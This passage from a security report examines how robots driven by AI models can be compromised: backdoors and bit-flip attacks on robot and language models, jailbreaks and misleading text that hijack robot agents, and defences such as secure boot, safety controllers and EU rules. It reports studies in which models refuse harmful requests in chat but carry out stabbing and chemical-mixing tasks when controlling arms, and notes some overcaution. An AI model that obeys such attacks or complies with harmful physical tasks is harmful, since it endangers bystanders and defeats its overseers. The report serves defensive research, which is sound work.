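Other researchers have put triggers into VLAs. VicOne's *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks* cites a 2025 experiment in which ordinary objects such as a coffee mug activated the hidden behaviour in up to 97% of attempts. *TrapVLA*, by Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), describes an attack, tested in simulation and on real robots, that also lets the attacker choose how the robot fails, for example by making it grasp slightly to one side of an object. A robot that misses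 its grasp by a constant distance looks badly calibrated, so a technician might spend a long time checking its joints and cameras before suspecting the model.

### A few bits among billions

A computer stores each of a model's weights as a string of bits, so flipping one bit changes one weight, sometimes by a large factor. Bits can flip by accident, and *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) lists cosmic rays, electromagnetic interference and voltage faults as causes. An attacker can also cause flips through Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which intensive use of one row of memory disturbs neighbouring rows.

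*PrisonBreak* (Coalson, Woo and colleagues, 2024) examined how many bits an attacker must change to stop a language model from refusing harmful requests. In ten open models, changing between 5 and 25 chosen bits was enough. The attack then succeeded on 80% to 98% of harmful requests and hardly affected the models' other abilities. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 112 billion bits, so 25 bits are about one in 4.5 billion. Models with weaker safety training needed fewer changes.

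The team also carried out the attack physically on an Nvidia graphics card, where it succeeded on 69% to 91% of harmful requests in five models. This required the attacker's program to run on the same card as the model, with the memory's error correction turned off. All ten models produced only text, so the result concerns a robot's language model, wherever it runs, but the team did not connect any of them to a robot.

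*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the first such study of VLAs. It tests weights stored in a compressed form with fewer bits, which is common in robots. In simulation, three chosen bit flips reduced the success rate of a model called OpenVLA from 88% to zero in 50 attempts, while 300 random flips left it working about as well as before. The chosen flips made each movement only modestly wrong, but the errors built up over roughly 200 steps. Researchers had expected compressed weights to be sturdier because a single flip cannot change them as drastically.

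The number of bit flips a VLA could withstand depended on how it produced movements. Models that output an action directly failed after one to five chosen flips. Models that refine a movement through repeated small corrections failed after about 100 to 300, which is more than physical attacks on memory have been shown to cause at chosen locations.

Gao and colleagues also report a test on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl. The unaltered model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. It never succeeded with changes equivalent to 100 chosen bit flips, but succeeded 16 times with 100 random ones. This is good evidence that such damage carries over from simulation to a physical robot, although the test covered one task and a collaborator loaded the altered weights through software instead of causing a memory fault.

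The same team tried to create a hidden trigger by flipping bits and failed, because the robot's ordinary performance collapsed too. Three months later, Zhao, Liu and colleagues succeeded with 68 flips (*FlipVLA*, 2026). They tested two VLAs, including Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, on four sets of simulated tasks. When the trigger object was in view, the success rate fell to between 0% and 9.9%. Without any added objects, it fell by at most 1.5 percentage points.

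In the most detailed test, the trigger was a red mug. The robot usually completed its task with mugs of other colours, though its success rate dropped to between 65% and 83% with orange ones, perhaps because orange resembles red. Zhao and colleagues tried only to make the robot fail at its task, not to make it harm anyone, and they ran no tests on a physical robot.

| Study | What changed | Where the team tested it | Main result |
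|---|---|---|---|
| Al Nahian and colleagues | Add-on to a planner | Written plans and simulation; demonstration on a real arm | 97.3% to 100% of harmful steps appear with a trigger |
| Zhang and colleagues | Planner for a robot dog | Data from simulation | Trigger works in 76.25% of cases |
| Liu and colleagues | VLA | Simulation and real robots | Attacker chooses the kind of failure |
| Coalson and colleagues | 5 to 25 bits of a language model | Text only, including a physical attack on a graphics card | Refusals break in ten models |
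| Gao and colleagues | 1 to 300 bits of a VLA | Simulation and a real arm | Task success falls to zero |
| Zhao and colleagues | 68 bits of a VLA | Simulation only | Robot fails when the trigger is in view |

### No reported case of a takeover followed by a changed model

All these experiments start with an attacker who can already change the model, and none involved breaking into a robot first. The Binghamton attacker controls part of the training. Coalson's attacker knows the model's weights and has a program on the same graphics card as the model. The two teams that flipped bits in VLAs assume the attacker knows the model in detail.

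The public attacks on robots have not included tampering with the model. Makris and Finisterre gained root access to Unitree robots over Bluetooth, but their demonstration only restarted the robots. Laflamme warned that an intruder on the G1 EDU could replace its image-recognition models with tampered ones, but the accounts of his work do not report that he did so. His warning is the closest anyone has come to connecting attacks on robots with research on tampered models. Huang and colleagues read the storage of a Go2 through its USB port and did not describe changing a model. VicOne links poisoned models to attacks on robot firmware and supports the link with laboratory research.

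An attacker who takes over a robot could therefore plausibly alter its model, but this has not been demonstrated. An attacker with root access would not need a memory fault to change a weight. However, root access to the robot would not give access to a model in a distant data centre, and a robot that checks its weights before loading them might reject an altered copy. An attacker who already controls the motors may also have little reason to alter the model. The main advantage of doing so is that the robot could behave normally for months before doing harm.

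### Why tests before shipping do not cover later changes

When a maker tests a robot's model before sale, the results apply only to the weights it tested. If someone changes the weights afterwards, those results are for a model the robot no longer runs. The bit-flip studies show that the two models can differ by only a few bits out of billions, with no change in file size.

Repeating the tests on robots already in use would catch some of these changes. Testers would immediately notice a VLA that fails every task. A language model that no longer refuses harmful requests may seem normal in daily use, but a standard set of such requests would reveal the change. A hidden trigger is much harder to find, because the model passes both kinds of test unless the tests happen to include the right word, object or patch of ground. Zhao and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both warn that ordinary evaluation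 may miss such behaviour for this reason.

Testers can improve their chances of exposing a tampered model by adding unusual inputs. In the Binghamton planners with 10 or 20 triggers, words that were not triggers set off the harmful plan in 1.6% to 2.5% of cases. At the 1.6% rate, a tester who added odd words to 200 requests would have about a 96% chance of seeing a harmful plan, if each attempt were independent. The real chance could be lower because accidental activations may cluster around certain words. No similar method is known for a trigger that depends on a rare object or the feel of the ground.

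Buyers often train a VLA further on their own tasks, but this does not reliably remove hidden behaviour. VicOne cites a May 2025 experiment called BadVLA in which the hidden behaviour survived such training. An owner who suspects tampering would do better to reinstall a known good copy of the weights, using a computer that the attacker does not control.

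## What alignment can and cannot do once the machine is compromised

An attacker who takes over a robot can bypass its model by controlling the software or hardware beneath it, give the model false information, or change the model itself. An attacker may also use the model to gain access to the robot. The protection a refusal provides differs in each case.

### Commanding the motors

UniPwn, a Bluetooth exploit from September 2025, gives an attacker root access to the computer that runs a Unitree robot's balance program. The attacker can then move the robot without prompting its language model.

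*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a takeover that researchers staged for the news service Yicai. Qu Shipei of the security company Darknavy took control of a Unitree humanoid. After about a minute, the light on its head turned from blue to red and it stopped responding to its controller. On Qu's command, it rushed at Yicai's reporter, swinging its fist. Qu's colleague Xiao Xuangan explained that an attacker who has gained control bypasses the official controller and commands the motors directly.

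A model's refusals do not matter here, because the robot would move the same way with the best-aligned model available or with no model at all.

### Deceiving the model

Some attackers may want to keep the model working, because it can recognise objects and plan tasks that they would otherwise have to program. If someone can rewrite a Go2's storage through its USB port, as the audit of that robot suggests, they could alter the words and images that reach the model. Refusals would still have some value, because the model can recognise a request to hurt someone, but it has no grounds to refuse a request that seems innocent and comes with a false picture of the room.

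Attackers can also deceive a model without taking over the robot. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes research in which text placed in a system's surroundings hijacked its decisions. In August 2026 a team called BT6 presented related tests on a Go2 controlled by two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, Google DeepMind's reasoning model for robots. Antipov (2026) reports in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* that BT6 made the robot behave aggressively using only what it heard and saw, without stealing a password or changing the firmware. Antipov gives no success rates. Better training could help against this kind of attack, because the software around the model still works as intended.

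### Changing the model

An attacker who can alter a model's weights can also control what it refuses. Coalson and colleagues, for example, stopped language models from refusing harmful requests by changing 5 to 25 bits. The maker's alignment work then no longer protects anyone. However, a model with a hidden trigger may still refuse most harmful requests, leading its owner to believe it is safe.

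### Entering through the model

Refusals matter most when an attacker tries to get in through the model, because the model can then stop the attack before the takeover. In their announcement of a talk at a hacker congress, Qu and colleagues write that a single spoken or typed sentence was enough to jailbreak the language-model agent on a Unitree humanoid and then gain root access. A model that resisted that sentence would have blocked this attack, but not the chat_go attack on the G1 EDU, which bypassed the model.

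Press reports connect the voice attack with GEEKCon, a hacking contest held in Shanghai in 2025. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that compromised robots there spread attacks to other units. The first-hand evidence is weaker than the press reports suggest. Qu and colleagues describe the attack but do not mention GEEKCon, while Qiao describes a takeover but does not say that it began with speech. There is good evidence that a spoken sentence could lead to root access on a Unitree robot, but little evidence about what happened on stage in Shanghai or how reliably the sentence worked.

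The sentence was so powerful partly because the agent could reach software that ran as root. Unitree could therefore also give the agent fewer privileges, so that a successful jailbreak would not compromise the whole computer.

### The argument, premise by premise

Huang and colleagues concluded from their Go2 audit that even a perfectly aligned model cannot make up for weak security. A stricter version of their argument has two premises:

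1. Alignment acts only through the model's outputs.
2. Root access controls what reaches the model and what happens to its outputs.

It follows that alignment cannot bind an attacker who has root access.

The first premise holds if "outputs" includes more than refusals. A model can also warn its operator, ask a question or request a stop, and training affects how readily it does any of these. But its values affect the world only when a program or person acts on its outputs. A model might also help prevent a takeover, for instance by finding flaws in the robot's code, but this help is also an output, produced before the attacker has root access.

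The second premise depends on which computers the attacker controls. Root access to the G1's motion computer gives the attacker control of the legs, but not necessarily of everything the model receives. A model in a data centre also runs on somebody else's machine, so its provider can read a warning in the model's answer before the answer goes back to the robot.

The argument also needs a third premise, that the attacker can manage without the model's cooperation. Making a humanoid walk into someone requires only the motion program. Finding a particular bottle in a strange kitchen and pouring it out requires much more skill, which the attacker loses if the model refuses. But general-purpose models can now control robot arms without training for the task, so an attacker with root access could switch to a model that refuses less. In that case, the refusal delays the attacker but does not prevent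 the harm.

With these additions, the argument is sound for a complete takeover, in which the attacker controls everything between the sensors, the model and the motors. Many of the attacks described so far gave the attacker less control.

### When the model is still in the loop

An intruder who can send a robot requests but cannot rewrite its software still needs the model to comply. This could be a guest who speaks to the robot, or someone with a stolen login that only gives access to the planning program. How much protection the model provides depends on how reliably it refuses harmful requests while controlling a robot, and the results of recent experiments on this differ greatly.

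*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on five unsafe tasks, such as stabbing a baby doll or putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions. When they controlled a simulated two-armed robot, they refused only 18% to 25%, depending on how they gave it commands. On the physical robot, models that chose the position of the gripper refused 18% of 612 trials, and models that chose the angle of each joint refused 41% of 252. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every written request but none of its trials on the physical robot.

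Sun and colleagues asked models to put a lithium power bank into water. The models refused in 68 of 70 samples when they only had to write a plan for the robot, but in none of the trials in which they controlled its arms. They had the same list of objects in both settings, so missing information does not explain the drop in refusals.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) studied requests that are innocent in themselves but dangerous because of something in the scene, such as an instruction to put a knife down when the only free surface is a child's toy box. It tested six models in 11,480 runs, some in chat and some controlling a simulated arm. The models chose the dangerous action in 14% of the hazardous runs in chat and 47% of those in the simulator.

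The increase occurred only in the three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rose from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31% with no trend.

Alt's results for the GPT models are hard to reconcile with Sun's, and harder still with those of a small study, *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (Grover, 2026). In that study, GPT-6 Astra, one of the models that did well in Alt's tests, controlled a low-cost robot arm. It attempted the harmful task in all 15 trials and completed it in four.

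The way each team connected the model to the robot may explain the difference. Alt's models could speak to the operator and used ready-made skills such as picking up and pouring. In Grover's set-up, the model could decline only by using a command meant for goals that could not be achieved. When Grover showed the model the same camera images and asked beforehand whether it would carry out the instruction, its answers would have stopped all 15 harmful tasks and none of 15 harmless ones. The model could evidently tell the tasks apart, but the control program never prompted it to do so. No one has tested this explanation across all three set-ups.

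After a partial compromise, alignment may still obstruct the attacker or do almost nothing, depending on the model and how the developer has connected it. Persistence also helps an intruder. When a simulated operator insisted after a refusal, without offering new information about the hazard, Alt's models gave in about twice as often when controlling robots as in chat.

### Whether a model would notice a takeover

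An intact model might detect and report that its camera images contradict its other sensors, or that its arm has moved without a command. No published experiment appears to test this on a compromised robot. The nearest evidence, from tests of ordinary hazards, is discouraging.

Sun and colleagues found that only 12 of 214 safety refusals on the real robot came after the task had begun. In 11 of those 12, the warning sign was already legible in the first image. They conclude that models check for harm once at the start and rarely again. A takeover can begin at any time, so a model that checks only at the start could easily miss one that begins later.

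Noticing a danger does not reliably change what a model does, either. In 73% of the unsafe runs in Alt's study, the model had flagged the hazard before it acted. In 32% of the unsafe runs where it controlled the robot step by step, it never mentioned the hazard. These models received images from only their last three turns, and the program did not pass their earlier reasoning back to them. Such a short memory would make gradual tampering harder to spot, though a developer could lengthen it.

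A warning must also reach someone who can act on it. If it travels through the compromised computer, the attacker can delete it. If the model runs in a data centre, its provider could pass on a warning by another route, but only while the attacker keeps sending the model data. An attacker who commands the motors directly can disconnect the model. Even an attentive model cannot detect false inputs if they all agree with one another.

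### How well models resist manipulation

Making the model harder to manipulate would help against attackers who enter through it. The University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* describes a 2024 program for such attacks, RoboPAIR, which automatically searches for prompts that jailbreak a robot's model. Within days it had succeeded every time against three systems: a Go2, a wheeled robot that used ChatGPT, and a driving simulator from Nvidia. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of research on robot models, lists blocking emergency exits and deliberately colliding with people among the actions that RoboPAIR induced.

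A harmful request that a model accepts does not always lead to physical harm. In *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave openly malicious instructions to a small language model that controlled a simulated household robot. In every category of harm, the model accepted fewer than 55% of the instructions, and the robot carried out fewer than 30% of those the model accepted.

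Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five attacks, including RoboPAIR, against a simulated household robot in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*. With no extra protection, 47.74% of the attacks ended in the intended harm. The robot completed only 64.77% of its harmless tasks, so some of the attacks probably failed because it could not carry out the task, not because its model refused. The robot's main model was GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, and a newer model might do better. But BT6 influenced the Go2 through Gemini Robotics-ER 2, which Google DeepMind released only in July 2026.

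Even if the model resisted every attempt to manipulate it, attackers would have other ways into the robot. The BT6 team also examined the Go2's firmware and reported several flaws that let an attacker run code over the local network, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth without going through the model.

### An illustrative sum

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of risk combine. The figures are invented, since nobody has published reliable rates for either kind. Suppose that a robot has a 1% chance of a takeover each year, and that one takeover in ten causes harm. Suppose also that the model, with no attacker involved, has a 0.2% chance of causing harm each year. Because both risks are small, the total is close to their sum:

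yearly risk ≈ chance of takeover × chance that a takeover causes harm + model's own harm rate

| | Harm after a takeover | Harm from the model itself | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.30% |
| Model's harm rate cut to a tenth | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| Takeovers cut to a tenth | 0.01% | 0.20% | 0.21% |
| Both | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.03% |

With these figures, improving the model at first reduces risk more than improving security does. Once the model has been improved, takeovers account for five-sixths of the remaining risk, and further improvements to the model cannot bring the total below 0.1%.

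That limit assumes that no attacker gets in through the model. The share of takeovers that begin with a jailbreak is unknown, but if it were a quarter, a model that nobody could manipulate would prevent those as well, and the limit would fall to 0.075%.

The average also doesn't show how harm might be spread over time. A fleet of 1,000 robots with these figures would have about one harmful takeover a year on average, but a wormable flaw could mean several years with none and then dozens within days. A fault in the model could also affect the whole fleet at once if every robot runs the same version.

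### A secure robot with a badly aligned model

Security alone also has a limit. In the example, a robot that nobody could break into would still have a yearly risk of 0.2%, because its model could issue harmful commands. Signed software and locked ports protect the model's commands from tampering, but they don't stop harmful ones from reaching the motors.

None of the trials by Sun, Alt or Grover involved a break-in, and the failures had several causes. Sun and colleagues found that the most common was failing to recognise an object, a problem of perception more than of values. In other trials the model identified the objects but failed to predict what would happen. Bleach and ammonia give off toxic gas when mixed. Claude Fable 5.1 read the labels on containers of both in 21 of 22 trials, and in 18 of those 21 it still tried to pour them together. In three trials GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified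 a doll and stabbed it anyway. Sun and colleagues count only this last kind of failure as an alignment failure in the narrow sense, but a bystander would need protection from all of them.

Huang and colleagues audited the Go2 and say that the dominant risks come from the infrastructure around the model. Nine of the ten flaws they found are outside the model, but they did not measure how often each flaw leads to harm, so their audit cannot show which kind of risk is greater.

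Xu Zikai, another researcher Qiao interviewed, said that an out-of-control robot had injured someone's foot at his company. He also mentioned a robot dog that ran into children at a conference in Beijing in August 2025. Qiao does not report what caused either accident.

### When a model suspects tampering

If a model suspects that someone has tampered with its robot, it can carry on, stop or refuse new tasks. Carrying on may serve the attacker. Stopping can be dangerous for a walking robot or a car in traffic. Refusing new tasks is usually safer than either, but a hospital robot that refuses to deliver medicine can harm a patient.

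A model that suspects tampering will often be wrong. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each with the example's 1% yearly chance of takeover, would have about ten takeovers a year. If each robot's model wrongly suspected tampering on one day in a thousand, the fleet would also produce about 365 false alarms a year. Even if the models detected every takeover, fewer than 3% of the alarms would be real.

Models already refuse some tasks because they are unsure. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the joints of the real robot, one task was to put a screwdriver into a toaster. It refused in half of the trials because it could not confirm that the toaster was unplugged and cool. This caution was sensible, but Alt found that the safest models also showed signs of overcaution when there was no hazard.

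Wang and colleagues tested guardrails, separate programs that inspect a robot's requests, plans or movements and block any that seem dangerous. The strictest guardrail checked every movement and reduced the attack success rate from 47.74% to 5.75%, but it also blocked 91% of harmless instructions. A milder guardrail, which checked only the text of requests, blocked 2.68% of harmless instructions and let 20.1% of attacks succeed. These programs look for harmful behaviour rather than signs of a takeover, but a model checking for tampering would face the same trade-off between stopping attacks and allowing harmless instructions.

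An attacker could also make the model suspicious on purpose. *FreezeVLA* (2025) describes altered images that make a vision-language-action model (VLA) stop acting regardless of its instructions, though the attacker needs full knowledge of the model to create them. If a model stops whenever it is uncertain, an attacker who only wants to disable the robot could do so by making the model uncertain.

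Letting a model reject its operator whenever it suspects a takeover would make matters worse. It would give attackers another reason to deceive the model, because a convincing false alarm could lock the real operator out. BT6 described cases in which an attacker's earlier input made the robot ignore, delay or reinterpret later commands.

A model that suspects its robot has been compromised should be able to limit what the robot does, but not change who commands it. The model could decline new tasks, have the motion program bring the robot into a stable posture, and alert a person through a channel outside the robot if there is one. It should still obey an authenticated command to stop. A person who has checked the machine can then let it resume work, so a false alarm delays the owner's work but gives an attacker no new control over the robot.

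## Defences below the model and the laws that require them

A maker can protect most of a robot without changing its model. Sabouri rates protections for robot dogs' communication links at 7 to 9 on a nine-point scale of technical maturity, meaning they are in or near everyday use. Protections for the robot's perception and its human operator rate only 3 to 5. Encryption and login checks are ready to install, so immature technology does not explain why some robots lack them.

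### A separate secret for every robot

The factory can give each robot its own secret key, ideally one that a security chip generates and never releases. The maker keeps only the matching public key, which can verify the robot's answers but cannot produce them. Secrets extracted from one robot then don't work on another, so an attacker using UniPwn could not have used one extracted key against every Unitree robot in range. The extra work is mainly recording a key for every unit at the factory and setting up a new one whenever a board is replaced.

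Giving each robot its own key helps only if the maker's server limits what each key may do. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a researcher who extracted the digital certificate from one Shark robot vacuum and used it to control another, including the live camera on models that have one. Each vacuum had its own certificate, but SharkNinja let each certificate command other vacuums in the same cloud region. The company fixed this on its servers in July 2026. Unitree's cloud had a related flaw that released a G1 EDU's key to people who did not own the robot.

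### Pairing that needs the owner's hand

A robot can keep its set-up mode closed until someone presses a button on its body, then open it for a minute or two, so that a passer-by cannot start set-up from across the room. It can also require the phone to prove that it has a code printed on the robot without transmitting the code, so that nobody can intercept it by radio. This would have stopped a stranger from using either Bluetooth takeover of Unitree's robots, provided that the robot ignored all set-up messages until someone pressed the button. The check has to come before any processing, unlike in the Autel car charger, which processed a card's reply before deciding whether to accept the card.

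Each button press should authorise only one action. In 2022, the tap that opened a Tesla also let a stranger add a key. If the robot also sent the maker's cloud a signed message reporting the press, nobody could claim an unowned Go2 without touching it.

A button protects a robot in a private home better than one in a hotel lobby, where guests can also press it. The owner of a public robot can put the button behind a locked cover. The method is tedious for large fleets, since enrolling 200 robots at two minutes each takes almost seven hours. Fleet owners will want a way to enrol many robots at once, and that method needs equally strong checks.

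### Secure boot and signed updates

Secure boot begins with a small program in read-only memory, which nobody can change after the chip is made. The chip also stores a fingerprint of the maker's public key, usually in fuses that the factory burns once. When the robot starts, the first program calculates a *hash* of the next program, a short number that changes if any bit of that program changes. It then uses the public key to check that the maker signed the hash, and starts the next program only if the signature is valid. Each later stage checks the one after it in the same way.

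The robot can check an update the same way before installing it. A counter that only goes up lets the robot reject older versions with known flaws.

Secure boot would have stopped the Go2 from starting software that had been altered through its USB port. Signatures would also address the weakness in Unitree's update files, which is that an attacker can recover the key material that protects them. A robot needs only the public key to check a signature, and an attacker who extracts that key cannot use it to sign a forged update.

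UniPwn and the G1 EDU attacks exploited mistakes in Unitree's own software, which secure boot would have started as usual. Secure boot would still have made it harder for an attacker to keep access after a restart, giving the owner a better chance of recovering the robot. That benefit disappears if the signed software runs scripts from an unverified part of storage.

Determined people with the hardware on a bench can sometimes defeat secure boot, as PCA Cyber Security did on the Nissan Leaf. The maker also has to keep its signing key safe for as long as the robots are in use, because anyone who steals the key can sign any software with it, and the maker may be unable to update its robots at all if the key is lost.

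### Checking the model's weights

Secure boot often covers the start-up programs and operating system but not the large file that holds a model's weights. A maker can sign a hash of that file and have the robot recalculate the hash before loading the model. The check would catch even a three-bit change to the stored file. It is also fast enough to run at every start. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 gigabytes, which a computer hashing 2 gigabytes a second can check in seven seconds.

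A valid signature shows that the file is the one the maker approved, but it doesn't show that the model is safe. In the Binghamton experiments, the hidden triggers entered during training, so a maker who failed to notice them would have signed them too. The triggers were in a small add-on, so the check has to include add-ons as well as the main model. Checking the file also misses bits that flip in memory after the model has loaded. Error-correcting memory gives some protection against those flips, and Coalson and colleagues had to switch it off for their physical attack.

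An owner cannot trust a robot's report about its software if an attacker may control the program that makes the report. *Remote attestation* therefore has another computer decide whether the software is intact. While the robot starts, a security chip records the hash of each program, and of the model's weights if the maker has included them. The owner's server then sends a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, using a key that never leaves the chip. The server compares the hashes with a list of approved versions.

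This would be especially useful to rental companies and buyers of used robots. But the report covers only what the chip measured when the software loaded, so a robot that someone takes over by Bluetooth an hour later could still send a clean report. Each time owners train a vision-language-action model (VLA) on their own tasks, its hash also changes, and they have to add the new version to the approved list.

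### The flaw in Caliptra

Caliptra is an open design for the kind of security chip that secure boot and attestation rely on. Chip makers can build it into larger processors, mainly for data centres. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published on 2 December, describes work by the AI company's Frontier Red Team on finding *logic bugs*, in which software breaks one of its own rules, often without crashing. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* that the findings included a previously undisclosed bug in Caliptra. Antipov (2026) identifies it in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* as CVE-2026-11835 and says Caliptra's developers have fixed it.

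NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026) describes a flaw that let an attacker change firmware after Caliptra had approved it but before it was loaded. Attestation still reported the hash of the original version, so an owner's server would have received a clean report about a chip running altered firmware. The firmware check and attestation failed together because both relied on the same measurement.

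The record gives the flaw a medium severity score of 5.6, because the attack is complex and the attacker must already have compromised a neighbouring controller that can reach the same memory. The flaw affects two versions of the program in Caliptra's read-only memory. Chips made with a later version have the correction, but a download cannot normally replace the read-only memory in a finished chip. The record dates from August 2026, four months before Anthropic's report. None of the robots described so far is known to use Caliptra.

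Nvidia's security researchers found a different error in Caliptra's update software. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) lists the error with a score of 7.2, and later versions also fix it. These findings do not make Caliptra a worse choice than a closed design. Outsiders could find the errors partly because they could read the design, whereas Mayoral-Vilches found little public documentation of secure boot on the G1's Rockchip processor.

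Servers have similar problems. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes a flaw in EDK II, an open-source project that underlies most server firmware, and warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reports that attackers can use the flaw to bypass secure boot. A robot whose model runs in a data centre depends on servers of this general kind, and its owner usually cannot check them.

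### Separating the AI computer from the motion computer

A robot maker can put the language model, voice service, Bluetooth and cloud connection on one computer and balance control on a separate motion computer. The motion computer accepts only a short list of commands over a single link, such as a walking direction or a target for the hand. It checks the source of each command, rejects values outside fixed limits and brings the robot to a safe stop if messages stop arriving. It accepts no files from the other computer and has its own secure boot.

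The G1 does not divide the work this way, so the chatbot's file-handling flaw gave Laflamme root access to the motion computer. With stricter separation, the flaw would have given him access only to the AI computer. He could still have sent ordinary walking commands, but could not have removed the motion computer's limits on them.

Separation protects less when a VLA controls the whole arm, because the link must carry a stream of joint targets instead of a few named skills. The motion computer can still limit how fast each joint moves, but it cannot easily distinguish a permitted movement that clears a table from one that knocks over a lamp. A second computer adds cost, weight and a little delay, although some robots already have two.

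### A safety controller that works whatever the software asks

An independent safety controller is a small processor that only enforces limits. If the robot exceeds one, the controller slows it, stops it or cuts the power. The controller has its own wiring to the motors and reads speed and force from its own sensors, because an attacker who controls the motion computer could report false values. Designers often use two processing channels that compare results, so that one fault cannot disable the protection. The controller should have no radio, and changing its limits should require physical access and authorisation.

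Speed limits are effective because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

Cutting a G1's top speed by three quarters, to half a metre a second, reduces its kinetic energy to a sixteenth, from about 70 joules to about 4.4. In the takeover staged for Yicai, such a limit would have slowed the robot's rush at the reporter and its punch, even though the attacker controlled the software. To keep the robot from reaching the reporter, the controller would also have needed a sensor that detects people.

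These controllers are well established on fixed factory arms but much harder to build for a humanoid. A robot that stumbles may have to move a leg quickly to stay upright, so a strict limit can make it fall. Even in the Siemens work cell, the robot relies on Unitree's own balancing software to stay upright when it stops. A maker could set strict limits for the arms and looser ones for the legs, but an attacker could still walk the robot into someone.

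Some kinds of harm also don't depend on speed or force. For example, a robot can pour bleach into ammonia slowly and gently. Preventing that requires a model that refuses or a separate judge of its plans, such as PROTEA.

### What the law requires

Cars have had binding cybersecurity rules for several years. The main European rules for robots are only now taking effect.

| Rule | What it covers | Status in December 2026 | Main security requirement |
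|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Road vehicles in countries that apply it | In force; all new cars in the EU since July 2024 | A certified system for managing cyber risk |
| Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU, including most robots | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Protection of safety-critical software against corruption |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Most products with software sold in the EU, but not cars | Reporting since 11 September 2026; the rest from 11 December 2027 | Secure defaults, updates and repair of flaws |
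| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | Published; voluntary | Cybersecurity where it affects safety |
| ISO standard for robots that must balance | Industrial mobile robots | Committee draft | Not yet settled |

Under UN Regulation 155, a carmaker must show the approval authority that it has a system for identifying and managing cyber risks during development, production and use. The certificate for this system lasts up to three years. The carmaker must then show how it applied the system to each type of car, and without approval it cannot sell that type in a country that requires the regulation. It must also monitor attacks after sale and report to the authority at least once a year. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars instead.

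ISO/SAE 21434, published in 2021, describes the engineering work behind such a system. Engineers list what an attacker could damage, trace the possible routes, and rate each one by feasibility and potential harm. They then decide whether to remove, reduce or accept the risk. The standard does not require a particular type of encryption or chip. Carmakers can use it as evidence for approval but do not have to follow it.

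Neither document guarantees a quick repair, as the slow patching of PerfektBlue showed. But an authority can withhold approval from a carmaker, while no comparable body approves a typical household robot before sale.

### The Machinery Regulation

The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. The EU corrected the date from 14 January, according to a table of changes by IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* notes that there is no transition period in which makers can choose between the old and new rules. Robots that reach the market before 20 January 2027 fall under the old directive, so nobody will have to rebuild them to meet the new requirements.

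Point 1.1.9 of Annex III to the Regulation is titled "Protection against corruption". It contains four main duties for makers:

- Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- Makers must identify the software and data on which safety depends, and protect them against accidental and deliberate corruption.
- The machine must be able to show which safety software is installed.
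- The machine must collect evidence of changes to that software or its configuration, whether legitimate or not.

Point 1.2.1 adds that control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders that could create a hazard. It also requires a log of safety-software versions and interventions, kept available for five years after each upload. A robot that any passer-by could take over through its set-up link would probably not comply with these rules. But the Regulation leaves the method to the maker and does not specifically require secure boot, attestation or a pairing button. According to Nemko Digital, a certification company, the draft European standard prEN 50742 is meant to fill in the details of point 1.1.9.

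Industry groups asked the European Commission to delay point 1.1.9 and the logging requirement until 11 December 2027, but did not ask to delay the duty to withstand malicious attempts. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), published in August by the French occupational safety organisation EUROGIP, still gives 20 January 2027 as the start date and mentions no exception for point 1.1.9 or logging.

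### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, applies to most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. From 11 December 2027, makers will have to sell products in a secure default configuration and without known exploitable flaws. They will also have to protect products against unauthorised access, limit their attack surfaces, and repair flaws without delay. Makers must provide free security updates for at least five years, unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. Where suitable, updates must be automatic by default, with a way to opt out.

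The Go2's trivial factory password would clearly fall short of the Act's requirement for secure defaults. In 2025 Unitree told researchers that a fix for UniPwn might take years, which would be hard to defend under the requirement to repair flaws without delay. The Act also requires makers to publish a contact address for reports of flaws, which Unitree set up only after two weeks of talks with those researchers.

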